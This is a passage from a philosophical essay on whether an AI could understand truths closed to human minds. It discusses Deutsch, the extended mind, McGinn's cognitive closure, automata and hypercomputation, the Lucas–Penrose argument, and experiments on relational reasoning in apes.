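Deutsch thinks technology can overcome all these limits. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to make our own thinking just as fast. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he adds that people have used pencil and paper this way for centuries, and he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

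In the vehicle analogy, this is like fitting a motor to the bicycle. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI's chips would keep it permanently ahead, since people can use those chips too. If the AI also gets better hardware, it may stay faster forever, but Deutsch's argument doesn't require people to keep up, because he expects a difference in speed.

Patel objected to the idea that we can expand human speed and memory easily and without limit. The objection is strong, because a tool's added speed or memory only helps if the person can use it. A notebook gives you more storage but doesn't let you relate more than about four things at once, and a computer does arithmetic faster without making you understand the results any faster. Its output still has to reach you through your eyes and ears. If people take in information at about 100 bits per second, as Lawrence estimates, just reading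 the weights of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 5,000 years. Griffiths makes the related point that AI systems can copy what they have learned directly into one another, while people have to rely on language and teaching.

Getting around this would require a device that connects to the brain and becomes part of how it thinks. No law of physics seems to rule out such a device, and the artificial brain parts in Deutsch's reply to Rees would work in the same way. But for the device to increase the number of things you can relate at once, the rest of the brain would have to learn to use it, and nobody knows how far an adult brain could do that.

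### Pencils, notebooks and the extended mind

Philosophers have long disputed whether outside tools can count as part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that they can. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in your head takes about a second, but rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the button press, so good players turn the shapes on the screen to see whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

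Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. When Otto wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off. Inga, who has a normal memory, just remembers it. They say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory does for her. They think this is reasonable because Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

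Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a thing can affect your thinking without being part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's case doesn't support Deutsch much. Otto understood the address when he wrote it down. If he had instead copied out a superintelligence's theory of gravity without following it, he could look up any line as easily as the address, but he still wouldn't understand the theory. Memorising the theory wouldn't help either, as Searle's example of the man who memorises the rule book shows. The argument for the extended mind is mostly about memory and belief, and understanding seems to need more than access to information.

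A commenter on LessWrong raised this objection to the remark about Einstein's pencil, arguing that if the pencil is essential, the understanding belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. The commenter thought Einstein's case works only because the important results went back into his brain, where he could keep reasoning with them. By contrast, the commenter said they could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but wouldn't have known what the rules were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them.

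That suggests testing whether a person understands a result by taking the tool away and asking them why the result is true, what would change if one assumption were different, and how they would start to rebuild it. Einstein could have answered such questions about his own theories without a pencil, even if the details would have taken him much longer, while a student who has copied an answer from an AI usually can't. By this test, people can use computers for a huge amount of work and still understand the outcome, much as an engineer understands a bridge without doing every sum. But the explanation has to become short enough, with enough familiar chunks, for one person to keep its main parts in mind at once. Otherwise, only the combined system of person and tool understands the result, and on some views nothing does.

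### Whether it would still be a human mind

You can't take an implant away in the same sense, because it is part of the person who answers the questions. The LessWrong commenter accepted that somebody whose brain slowly gained better hardware, with each addition smoothly integrated, could come to understand anything. But they thought this future self couldn't come back and explain it to them. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence and so can't show that human intelligence is universal.

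Deutsch has a fair answer if the worry is that you would become somebody else. A four-year-old can't follow calculus, and her brain will change a great deal before she can. Nobody thinks that she is a different person when she passes the exam at 18, or that at four she was incapable of ever learning calculus. It is also ordinary that a future self couldn't explain some things to an earlier one, since the 18-year-old couldn't have explained calculus to herself at four.

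This answer proves too much, because it also applies to apes. Deutsch thinks their brains could run a human mind, so if a mind can already understand whatever it could understand after any amount of rewiring, apes can understand quantum mechanics and we differ from them only in degree. Few people would describe apes that way. The child is different because humans normally grow up and go to school, while the ape would need surgery that no ape could invent or ask for.

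Augmented humans would be somewhere in between. We could want an implant, understand what it was for, and perhaps design it ourselves, which an ape can't do. If we improved ourselves in small steps and understood each step before taking it, Deutsch could reasonably say that the human mind had extended its own reach. If an AI designed the implant and we didn't understand how it worked until after the operation, our position would be much closer to the ape's.

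## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

If some truths don't fit the way human minds form ideas, people could not grasp them even with unlimited time and a perfect implant. This limit is called cognitive closure, a term from the philosopher Colin McGinn. His *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey's mind, for instance, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real.

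A thought is closed to human minds only if the obstacle to it is permanent and comes from the mind itself. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that we can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but any other creature in our position would have the same trouble, so this limit doesn't count as closure. Neither does ignorance that results from running out of time, money or interest.

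### Fodor and Chomsky on the limits of any mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's reasoning. A mind must have some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything. But any structure limits which beliefs a mind can form, so Fodor concluded that some truths must be unthinkable for us.

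This argument doesn't depend on biology, so it also applies to AI systems, which get a structure from their design and training. If Fodor is right, there are thoughts an AI can't have either, and a human and an AI might each be able to think things that the other can't.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. How parents pass on traits to their children was a problem before the discovery of DNA's structure, not a mystery. Chomsky thinks that people can do science because they are born with a "science-forming faculty", much as children can learn a language quickly because they are born expecting certain types of grammar. Those same expectations would make other types of grammar impossible for children to learn. Similarly, our science-forming faculty might steer us towards some theories and away from others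 that aliens with a different faculty could find.

Neither Fodor nor Chomsky names a particular truth that is closed to us. Vlerick objects that they also confuse ways of describing the world with the things described. Even if we could never understand one description of something, we might understand another. For example, physicists usually describe a quantum state with a list of complex numbers, but they can also use a Wigner function, which looks like an ordinary map of probabilities except that some of the values can be negative. The predictions are identical, so a creature that could never understand complex numbers might still be able to do quantum mechanics. A part of the world would be closed to us only if we couldn't use any of its true descriptions, and Fodor doesn't show that this is the case.

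### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn goes further and names a problem that he thinks people can never solve, which is how the brain produces consciousness. The argument works by elimination:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Introspection can't reveal this property.
3. Perceiving the brain can't reveal it.
4. Inference from what we introspect or perceive can't lead us to it.
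5. We have no other way to form a concept of it.
6. Human minds are therefore closed to it.

McGinn accepts step 1 because the alternative would be a miracle. We assume that life arose from lifeless matter in some natural way, whether or not we can find out how, and he thinks we should assume the same about consciousness. The missing explanation might be quite simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved long before language.

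Step 2 is the easiest to accept. If you have a toothache, you know directly what it feels like, but you can't learn how it depends on your brain by attending to it. Analysing the concept of pain wouldn't help either, just as you couldn't learn how living things arose by reflecting on the word "life".

For step 3, suppose you could look inside a living brain in any detail you liked. You would see its shape, colour and cells, but not what its owner was experiencing. McGinn asks readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would let us understand its link to consciousness, and predicts that they won't be able to. He thinks this is because our senses show us things arranged in space, and consciousness doesn't seem to be built from smaller things arranged in space. By contrast, we can picture how molecules sliding past one another make up a liquid.

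Step 4 is needed because scientists often infer things they can't see. McGinn thinks they do this by extending what they can see, as when they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. He argues that extending what we see of brain cells in this way wouldn't lead us to consciousness. Even if scientists are free to infer whatever best explains their observations, he argues, observations of the brain are purely physical and purely physical causes are enough to explain them, so nothing would ever require a scientist to introduce the property that explains consciousness.

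This step is weaker than it looks, because researchers don't have to rely on physical observations alone. They can record someone's brain activity while asking what the person is experiencing, then look for a theory that explains both. McGinn would probably reply that this only produces correlations, as he complains in a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*. But correlations can later be explained, as physicists did when they used molecules to explain the correlation between a gas's temperature and pressure.

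McGinn himself raises a problem for step 5. Our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either perception or introspection, so people must have at least one other way of forming concepts. He uses this to imagine a mind, perhaps God's, that thinks about brains and consciousness the way we think about numbers and could easily solve the mind-body problem. He thinks such a mind would have to be very different from ours. But we already form concepts this way in mathematics, and he doesn't show that we could never do the same for consciousness.

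Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, regards McGinn's thesis as more an intuition than an argument. The physicist John Tyndall had expressed the same intuition in 1868, when he told a scientific meeting that people lack the "intellectual organ" needed to reason from the brain to consciousness. Arias Domínguez compares McGinn's advice to that of the professor who told the young Max Planck, later a founder of quantum physics, that there was nothing left to discover in physics.

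If McGinn is right, greater intelligence alone wouldn't solve the mind-body problem. He says our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. An AI that thought as we do, only faster, would be stumped too. McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could solve the problem. If none could, the problem wouldn't be an example of something an AI could understand and we couldn't.

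### The argument from animals

Many people find closure plausible because humans are animals. Rats, dogs and monkeys each have a limit to what they can understand, and our brains evolved in the same way as theirs, so we probably have a limit too. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to survive, so natural selection wouldn't have favored the brainpower to do it.

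This is an argument from analogy, so it can show only that a limit on human thought is plausible. Erhan Demircioğlu defends it in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016) and compares it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in some ways, such as having sunlight and moons.

Even if every other animal has thoughts that are closed to it, humans might be an exception. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) compares other animals to adding machines and humans to universal computers. Every calculating device before the computer had a small, fixed set of abilities, so somebody who had seen only those devices might have wrongly concluded that any future machine would have one too. But Turing showed that even universal computers have limits. The comparison suggests that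 if people have limits of this sort, an AI has them as well.

Evolution is also a poor guide to what people can learn. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. Our brains have hardly changed since then, and physicists now use curved space-time to keep satellite navigation accurate. This is good evidence against inferring a specific limit from our origins but, like Hall's example of four-dimensional objects, weaker evidence that we have no limits at all.

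### Whether we could understand a question but not its answer

Daniel Dennett objects to the argument from animals. A dog will never know whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask questions, think about them and improve them. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, recalls Dennett making this point in a public debate, and doubts that we could perfectly understand a question whose answer was forever beyond us.

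The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argues that we can't fully understand a question if we can't conceive of its possible answers. As Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, Kriegel holds that to understand a question is to know what its possible answers are. If you understand the question "What is John's weight?", you may not know the answer, but you know that "150 pounds" could be one and that "Yes" couldn't. Rats don't worry about trigonometry, because they would need to understand some of it before it could puzzle them. On this view, if we had no idea what could explain consciousness, we wouldn't fully understand what we were asking.

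Knowing what type of answer to expect is easier than understanding the answer. McGinn describes a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that a gas in a sealed container pushes harder when heated, and wonder why. It would know that the answer had to be some sort of cause. But the cause is the motion of molecules too small to see, and such a mind could never form the idea of a molecule.

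Dennett also has a version of the objection about language. He imagines a library that contains every possible book. One of the books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short English sentences. He asks why we couldn't understand that book if we can understand each sentence in it. One reason is that we might understand all the sentences and still not see how they fit together. Another is that the best account in English might not be a good one. If the truth needs concepts that English speakers can't learn, no book in the library can explain it to them.

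In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggests that we can't ask some questions at all and can ask others only badly. A child who asks "Why doesn't Tuesday follow Sunday?" has noticed that the days have an order but hasn't quite managed to ask about it. When we ask how consciousness "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, we borrow words from other subjects, and we may be in the child's position. If so, Kriegel could be right that we don't fully understand the question, but that would be a sign of closure rather than an argument against it.

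Demircioğlu instead separates linguistic from non-linguistic closure. Animals can't grasp some things because they lack language. A hippopotamus can't think that it's Tuesday, to use Dennett's example. Other limits would remain even if the animal could understand questions. Colour vision is a plausible example. Dogs have two types of colour receptor, while most people have three. If a dog learned to talk, it could ask what red looks like, but it still couldn't see red as we do. Human language wouldn't remove limits of this type, so the objection from language gives no reason to think that humans are free of them.

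This reply achieves its modest aim of showing that human closure is possible. But the clearest examples of non-linguistic closure concern experience, and people can often explain things they can't experience. A colour-blind physicist can understand light. Zoologists have worked out how bats find insects by listening for echoes, though they don't know what it feels like to be a bat.

Some explanations may be closed to people because they use concepts that can be learned only through experiences people can't have. McGinn thinks this is true of a theory of how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. As *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* reconstructs his argument, understanding a theory requires grasping all its concepts, and this theory would include a concept of the bat's experiences, which you can grasp only if you can have them. Since people can't, they could never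 understand the theory. This is more persuasive than McGinn's main argument, but it covers much less, because it doesn't apply to theories of our own experiences, which we do know. An implant might also let people have experiences like a bat's, and an AI would have no advantage unless it could have them too.

### Having a theory without being able to picture it

Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. Vlerick and Boudry separate two conditions that philosophers tend to treat as one. In representational closure, a mind can't form the true theory at all, while in psychological closure it can state and use the theory but gets no intuitive grasp of it. People can also have a firm grasp of a false theory, as astronomers did of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth. So whether people feel they understand a theory doesn't show whether it is true.

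Four-dimensional geometry is a simple example. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. You can write each of its corners as a list of four numbers, each 0 or 1, so it has $2^4 = 16$ corners. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in exactly one place. Each corner therefore has four edges, and since every edge has two ends, there are $16 \times 4 / 2 = 32$ edges. To find a square face, you choose two of the four places to vary, which you can do in six ways, and fix each of the other two at 0 or 1, which you can do in four ways. That makes

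$$\binom{4}{2} \times 2^2 = 24$$

square faces. If the edges are one metre long, the distance between opposite corners is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}$, or exactly two metres. Anybody who can follow this arithmetic knows several true things about tesseracts, though few people, if any, can picture one as they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is stranger, because even the arithmetic has surprising results. Suppose a half-silvered mirror gives a photon, a particle of light, two possible paths. A second half-silvered mirror brings the paths together and sends the photon to detector A or detector B. Each path to a detector has an amplitude, which can be negative. To get the probability that the photon reaches a detector, you add the amplitudes for the available paths to it and square the total. Here the amplitudes are ½ and ½ for A, and ½ and −½ for B.

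If you block one path, only one amplitude is left for each detector, so each has a probability of ¼. The other half of the photons hit the block. If you open both paths, the probabilities are

$$P(A) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(B) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.$$

So when you remove an obstacle, photons stop arriving at B. Experiments confirm this, even when photons go through one at a time. Physicists can predict the result easily, but they still disagree about what the photon does on the way. The physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands quantum mechanics.

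These examples show that people can use a correct theory that baffles them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn overlooks this possibility. When McGinn later complains, writing about the mind and the brain, that "the head spins in theoretical disarray", he is describing a feeling of confusion. They conclude that he has shown, at most, that we would find the true theory of consciousness impossible to grasp intuitively. Scientists, they add, might still discover it.

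This is a strong objection to step 3 of McGinn's argument, where he asks readers what would make the mystery go away. It is less effective against step 4, which is about how people form concepts. If people couldn't form the concept the theory needed, they couldn't write the theory down. McGinn says that if God gave us the missing property, we would no longer be puzzled, so he thinks the difficulty is in reaching the concept. The better reply to step 4 is that scientists have already formed concepts very unlike anything they perceive, such as that of an amplitude, which isn't a smaller version of any object we can see.

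Psychological closure may not be permanent either. Boudry and colleagues, who now call it "imaginative closure", note that physics students at first have to trust the mathematics of quantum theory and calculate even trivial results. Experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they calculate anything. They develop this intuition partly through analogies, which can build on one another. People found it hard to believe that the earth goes round the sun until Newton compared an orbiting body to a cannonball fired so fast from a mountaintop that it never lands. Two centuries later, the solar system was familiar enough to serve as a first picture of the atom. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if people do reach a limit, it will feel like wading into a swamp, where each step is harder than the last, rather than hitting a wall.

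### Apes and quantum theory

Martin Rees suggests that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond apes, which combines the argument from animals with a claim about brainpower. McGinn thinks a bigger brain of the same type wouldn't help us understand consciousness, but on Rees's view some better brain could understand what ours can't.

Deutsch replies that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack, and that anything beyond their help would be magic. This doesn't rule out thoughts that are closed to human minds. He has a better answer to the comparison with apes. He thinks apes don't create explanations at all, so the gap between them and us is between having no explanations and having some. That gives us no reason to expect another gap of the same size above us.

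The comparison also fails because apes can't state quantum theory or use it to predict anything, so they can't be baffled by it. People invented the theories that baffle them most, and use them every day. We would be in the ape's position only if there were a theory we couldn't even write down, and our trouble with modern physics is no evidence of that. But Rees could still be right that some truth we haven't come across is beyond us, since we could be as unaware of it as apes are of quantum theory.

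### What could count as evidence

Nobody can give an example of a thought that they are unable to have; in McGinn's words, closure "never announces itself". It might still be possible to prove closure, because mathematicians sometimes prove that something exists without giving an example. For instance, there are more infinite decimals than computer programs, so there must be decimals that no program could print. But an AI can't print those decimals either, and nobody has a comparable proof that some thoughts are closed to humans and open to an AI.

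Boudry and colleagues argue that people who believe in closure must show that no possible combination of tools, mathematics and teamwork would bring us closer to a solution. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims that a particular problem, consciousness, is closed to us. To meet it, he would have to know what consciousness is, how human minds work and why the two don't match, but on his own theory he can't fully know what consciousness is. The demand is too strong for someone who only suspects that there is a limit somewhere, which Boudry and colleagues accept we can never rule out.

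McGinn did suggest what the mismatch might be. According to Vlerick, he conjectured that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding rules for how the elements combine, as they do in geometry and grammar, and that consciousness doesn't break up like this. A well-tested theory of human thought that implied people can't understand consciousness would be excellent evidence for McGinn's view. But his conjecture is speculative, and Vlerick doubts that it even fits sciences that rely heavily on statistics, such as epidemiology.

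A long history of failure is weaker evidence that a problem is closed to human minds. McGinn calls it suggestive but hardly conclusive, and even that may overstate its strength. Mathematicians tried to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. For most of that time they lacked the necessary mathematics, but they were able to invent it.

We know that dogs can't understand prime numbers because we understand them and have seen that dogs don't learn them. An AI might be able to observe a similar limit in us. Suppose it had a theory of some part of physics that correctly predicted the results of new experiments, but that no person could learn. This would be much better evidence that some thoughts are closed to human minds than an unsolved problem is, because the AI would have the answer.

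We would first need to know that there was something to learn. An AI with only a huge table of results, like the ones for the Rubik's cube, would have no insight for us to miss. To show that it has more than a table, the AI should be able to use the theory in situations unlike any it had met, and say what would happen if one of the laws were different. Ideally, it should also be able to teach the theory to an AI of a different design without just copying its own weights.

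To test whether an AI's theory is closed to human minds, talented people who wanted to learn it would need many years, good teachers and any tools they liked. If they kept making progress but died before they finished, the likely cause would be a resource limit. If they all got stuck at the same short step, however the AI explained it, and the step didn't require keeping too much in mind at once, closure would be a better explanation. It still wouldn't be certain, because a better teacher might come along later.

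It would also be hard to say which type of closure this was. People could copy out the AI's weights and, given enough time, calculate every prediction by hand. In a sense they would have written the theory down, so the closure might seem only psychological. But physicists know what the symbols in quantum theory stand for and can work out new consequences for themselves. People with a trillion copied weights would be more like the characters in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Boudry's example, who learn that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42 without knowing what it means. If representing part of the world requires a theory that you can reason with, as Vlerick and Boudry's account suggests, these people would still be representationally closed to that part of the world.

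If no AI ever found a theory that people couldn't learn, that would be only weak evidence against closure. An AI that learned mostly from human writing might have picked up human concepts and have the same limits on what it can think.

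## What a difference in kind would require

If an AI found a theory that no person could ever learn, we would still have to ask why people couldn't learn it. In Adler's terms, the difference would be superficial if the AI had more of something people have, such as working memory, and had passed a threshold that we hadn't. It would be radical if the AI had a capacity that no amount of time, memory, instruction or tools could give people.

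The word "tools" has to be limited to things that extend what a mind already has, as a notebook extends memory. If building in a missing part also counted as supplying a tool, hardly any physical difference would be radical, since even a lamp can pick up broadcasts once it has a receiver built in. A tool also has to leave the person with the capacity itself. Reading answers off a screen doesn't meet this requirement because it gives the person only the output.

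People who expect a difference in kind usually point to a stronger type of computation, to another threshold like the one between apes and humans, or to conscious experience.

### The ladder of automata

Computer scientists rank machines by the languages they can recognise. A language in this sense is a set of strings, and a machine recognises it by accepting every string in the set and no others. Each machine in this table can recognise a language that the one above it can't.

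| Machine | Memory | Can recognise | Cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Only its fixed states | Strings with an even number of a's | Strings of balanced brackets |
| Pushdown automaton | A pile that it can use only from the top | Strings of balanced brackets | Equal runs of a, b and c, such as aabbcc |
| Linear-bounded automaton | A tape as long as the input | Equal runs of a, b and c | Programs that eventually stop |
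| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Programs that eventually stop | Programs that never stop |

A pushdown automaton checks brackets by adding each opening bracket to its pile and removing one whenever it reads a closing bracket. It can compare a run of a's with a run of b's in the same way. But it has emptied the pile by the time it reaches the c's, so it has no record of how many there should be. A machine with a tape can go back and cross off one a, one b and one c on each pass.

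In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy uses this ladder to argue that people won't understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. People would be "not in the same class of automata" as the AI, just as a finite automaton can't recognise everything a Turing machine can. His example is a machine that can hold a trillion items in short-term memory, while people hold about seven. He concedes, though, that people would be in the same class if they had infinite time.

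That concession removes the difference in kind, and the example doesn't show one either. The rungs of the ladder differ in how much memory a machine can use as its input grows and in how it can access that memory. If you fix the length of the input, a finite automaton with enough states can do anything the higher machines can. A trillion is finite, so a machine that holds a trillion items is on the bottom rung with a machine that holds seven, though it has vastly more states.

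Yampolskiy has another argument, which doesn't need the ladder. Suppose a bank's neural network looks at a hundred facts about someone and turns down their mortgage. If the bank gives them the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that might have changed the decision. If it gives them the whole network, they learn nothing. A useful explanation would have to be shorter than the network without losing anything relevant, and that isn't always possible. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

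$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1,$$

so no method can shorten every string without losing information.

This shows that some decisions may have no explanation that is both short and complete. But Yampolskiy says that the same problem would arise if the bank had to explain the decision to another AI, so it doesn't separate AIs from people. The argument also depends on requiring perfect accuracy, though we can understand why water boils in a kettle without listing the position of every molecule.

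Yampolskiy also predicts that people couldn't grasp any concept that required an IQ of 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores only rank people against one another. On the usual scale, a score of 250 would occur in one person in about $10^{23}$, around a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. The scale doesn't measure how hard a concept is, so we can't use it to find a concept that people couldn't grasp.

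### Quantum computers and hypercomputers

An AI with a stronger type of computation would have to compute functions that no Turing machine can. Quantum computers can't do this, because ordinary computers can simulate them, but they compute some functions much faster. To find one marked entry in an unsorted list of a trillion, an ordinary computer has to look at about 500 billion entries on average. A quantum computer can do it in under a million steps, because its number of steps grows with the square root of the list's length. It would have an even bigger advantage in factoring large numbers. An AI with a quantum computer might therefore break codes that an ordinary computer would take far too long to break, but this difference in speed would be superficial.

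A quantum device can also produce truly random numbers, which no Turing machine can. This isn't much of an advantage, since a person can use the same device, and a coin is random enough for most purposes.

A machine that could compute something no Turing machine can is called a hypercomputer. The simplest design is a computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on. Since

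$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1,$$

it completes infinitely many steps in one second. To find out whether a program ever stops, you would have the machine run it and switch on a lamp if it stops. If the lamp is off after a second, the program never stops.

No physical hypercomputer is known, and nothing in physics suggests that anyone could build this one. Its hundredth step would have to take about $10^{-30}$ seconds, in which time light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton. Other proposals use black holes, around which time can pass at very different rates for the computer and its user. These proposals require a computer that runs forever without breaking down, and nobody knows whether the right sort of black hole exists.

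It would also be difficult to tell if we had a hypercomputer. Maguire and colleagues prove that no finite set of questions can establish which function a sealed box computes. A box that gives the right answer when asked whether each of a million programs stops might contain only a list of those answers. Finite tests can't prove that a pocket calculator adds, either, but we trust calculators because we know how they work. We could come to trust a hypercomputer in the same way if a well-tested theory of physics implied that it should work and its answers were right in every case we could check.

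Even then, the hypercomputer might not separate AIs from people. An AI on ordinary chips isn't a hypercomputer, so it would have to consult the device, and we could look at the lamp too. A radical difference would require an AI that used hypercomputation in its own thinking to reach ideas it could not pass on to us, which is far more than being told whether a program stops.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

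Some philosophers think the difference in computation favors humans, because human minds can do something no machine can. *Minds, machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) gives the best-known argument for this, which the physicist Roger Penrose developed in two books in 1989 and 1994.

The argument uses a theorem about formal systems that Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system $S$ that can do enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ about numbers that amounts to "$S$ cannot prove this sentence". If $S$ proved $G$, it could also prove that $G$ has a proof in $S$, which would contradict $G$. So a consistent $S$ can't prove $G$, which makes $G$ true.

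Lucas argues that any machine that proves things in arithmetic works like a formal system, so each machine has a sentence like $G$ that it can't prove. He says we can see that the sentence is true, so our minds can't be that machine. Adding $G$ to the machine's axioms would make a different machine, with a new sentence it couldn't prove.

The standard reply is that we may not be able to see that $G$ is true. What Gödel's reasoning gives us is

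$$\text{if } S \text{ is consistent, then } G,$$

and $S$ can prove that as well. To get $G$ by itself, we would have to know that $S$ is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. With a simple system this isn't a problem, because we can often study it from outside and satisfy ourselves that it is consistent. But if $S$ contained all of our own reasoning, we would have no outside position to study it from, and we would be no better off than the machine.

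The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects several of Lucas's answers to this. Lucas says that people do contradict themselves but treat this as a mistake and correct it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert both halves of a contradiction and correct neither. He also suggests that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Even if we do, that doesn't make the assumption true. A contradiction could also go unnoticed in our beliefs for a long time. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

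Penrose's later version requires mathematicians to know that their reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. Critics point to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for 11 years before someone found the error in 1890. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" results count, and that mathematicians can correct mistakes in the rest. But Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable too, so we would need another way to recognise results that really are.

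The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler reply, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it seems to be true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. This doesn't make Lucas's mind a lower type than ours, and a machine that can't prove its own Gödel sentence may not be a lower type either.

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. We don't know which is true. If the first is, humans would differ radically from any AI on digital chips, with humans having the extra capacity. If our minds work like a formal system, an AI that had a full description of them and good reason to trust them might know that our Gödel sentence was true when we couldn't prove it. We could do the same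 for the AI if we understood it well enough, so each side could have this advantage over the other at the same time.

### The gap between apes and humans

An AI might also differ from us as we differ from apes, without any stronger type of computation. Whether that would be a difference in kind depends partly on what changed between apes and us. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind", though he calls the difference "enormous" in a passage quoted in *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011).

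Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. Many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one thing being larger than another or two things looking alike. Penn and colleagues claim that only humans can compare relations when the things involved look nothing alike. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a nest doesn't look like a kennel.

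Much of their evidence comes from tests of whether animals understand "same" and "different". In one test, the animal sees a pair of pictures and must choose another pair that goes with it. If the first pair is AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD. Chimpanzees can pass this test, and other animals can pass versions with more pictures. This seems to show that they compare relations, but an animal can pass more easily by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one that is about as varied as the first.

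An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues separates these explanations. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the first display to two icons. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the display that consists of icon $i$. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits and two different icons have only 1 bit, while any number of identical icons has none. An animal that relied on variety should therefore still recognise "same" with two icons but have trouble with "different". The baboons did exactly that. They did as well as before on "same" and fell to chance on "different", while the change made no significant difference to the people.

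Animals also have trouble carrying the idea of sameness from one task to another. Some baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. When they then had to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% of new pairs right.

The best evidence that an animal can understand analogies comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In the early 1980s, researchers reported that she could judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener, and could complete similar analogies with shapes. Later tests showed that with the shapes she had only been counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as the same as a change of size and filling, because each involved two features. Nobody has replicated the padlock-and-key result.

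Experiments with scale models have had similar results. In one study, chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a model of a room, then looked for a real can in the room itself. Six out of seven did better than chance when each hiding place looked like its miniature, but only two did when the hiding places all looked identical and position was the only clue. Even those two might have memorised which spot in the model matched which spot in the room, because the four positions never changed. Children can use a model like this by the age of three.

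Penn and colleagues do not think the gap is radical in Adler's sense. They say in a note that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree, and they accept that the human ability evolved gradually. According to *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate*, Darwin held that if human mental powers were discontinuous with those of animals, they could not have come from natural selection. Penn and colleagues reject that claim, but in their reply to critics they concluded that their view was closer to Darwin's than to the views of many of their contemporaries.

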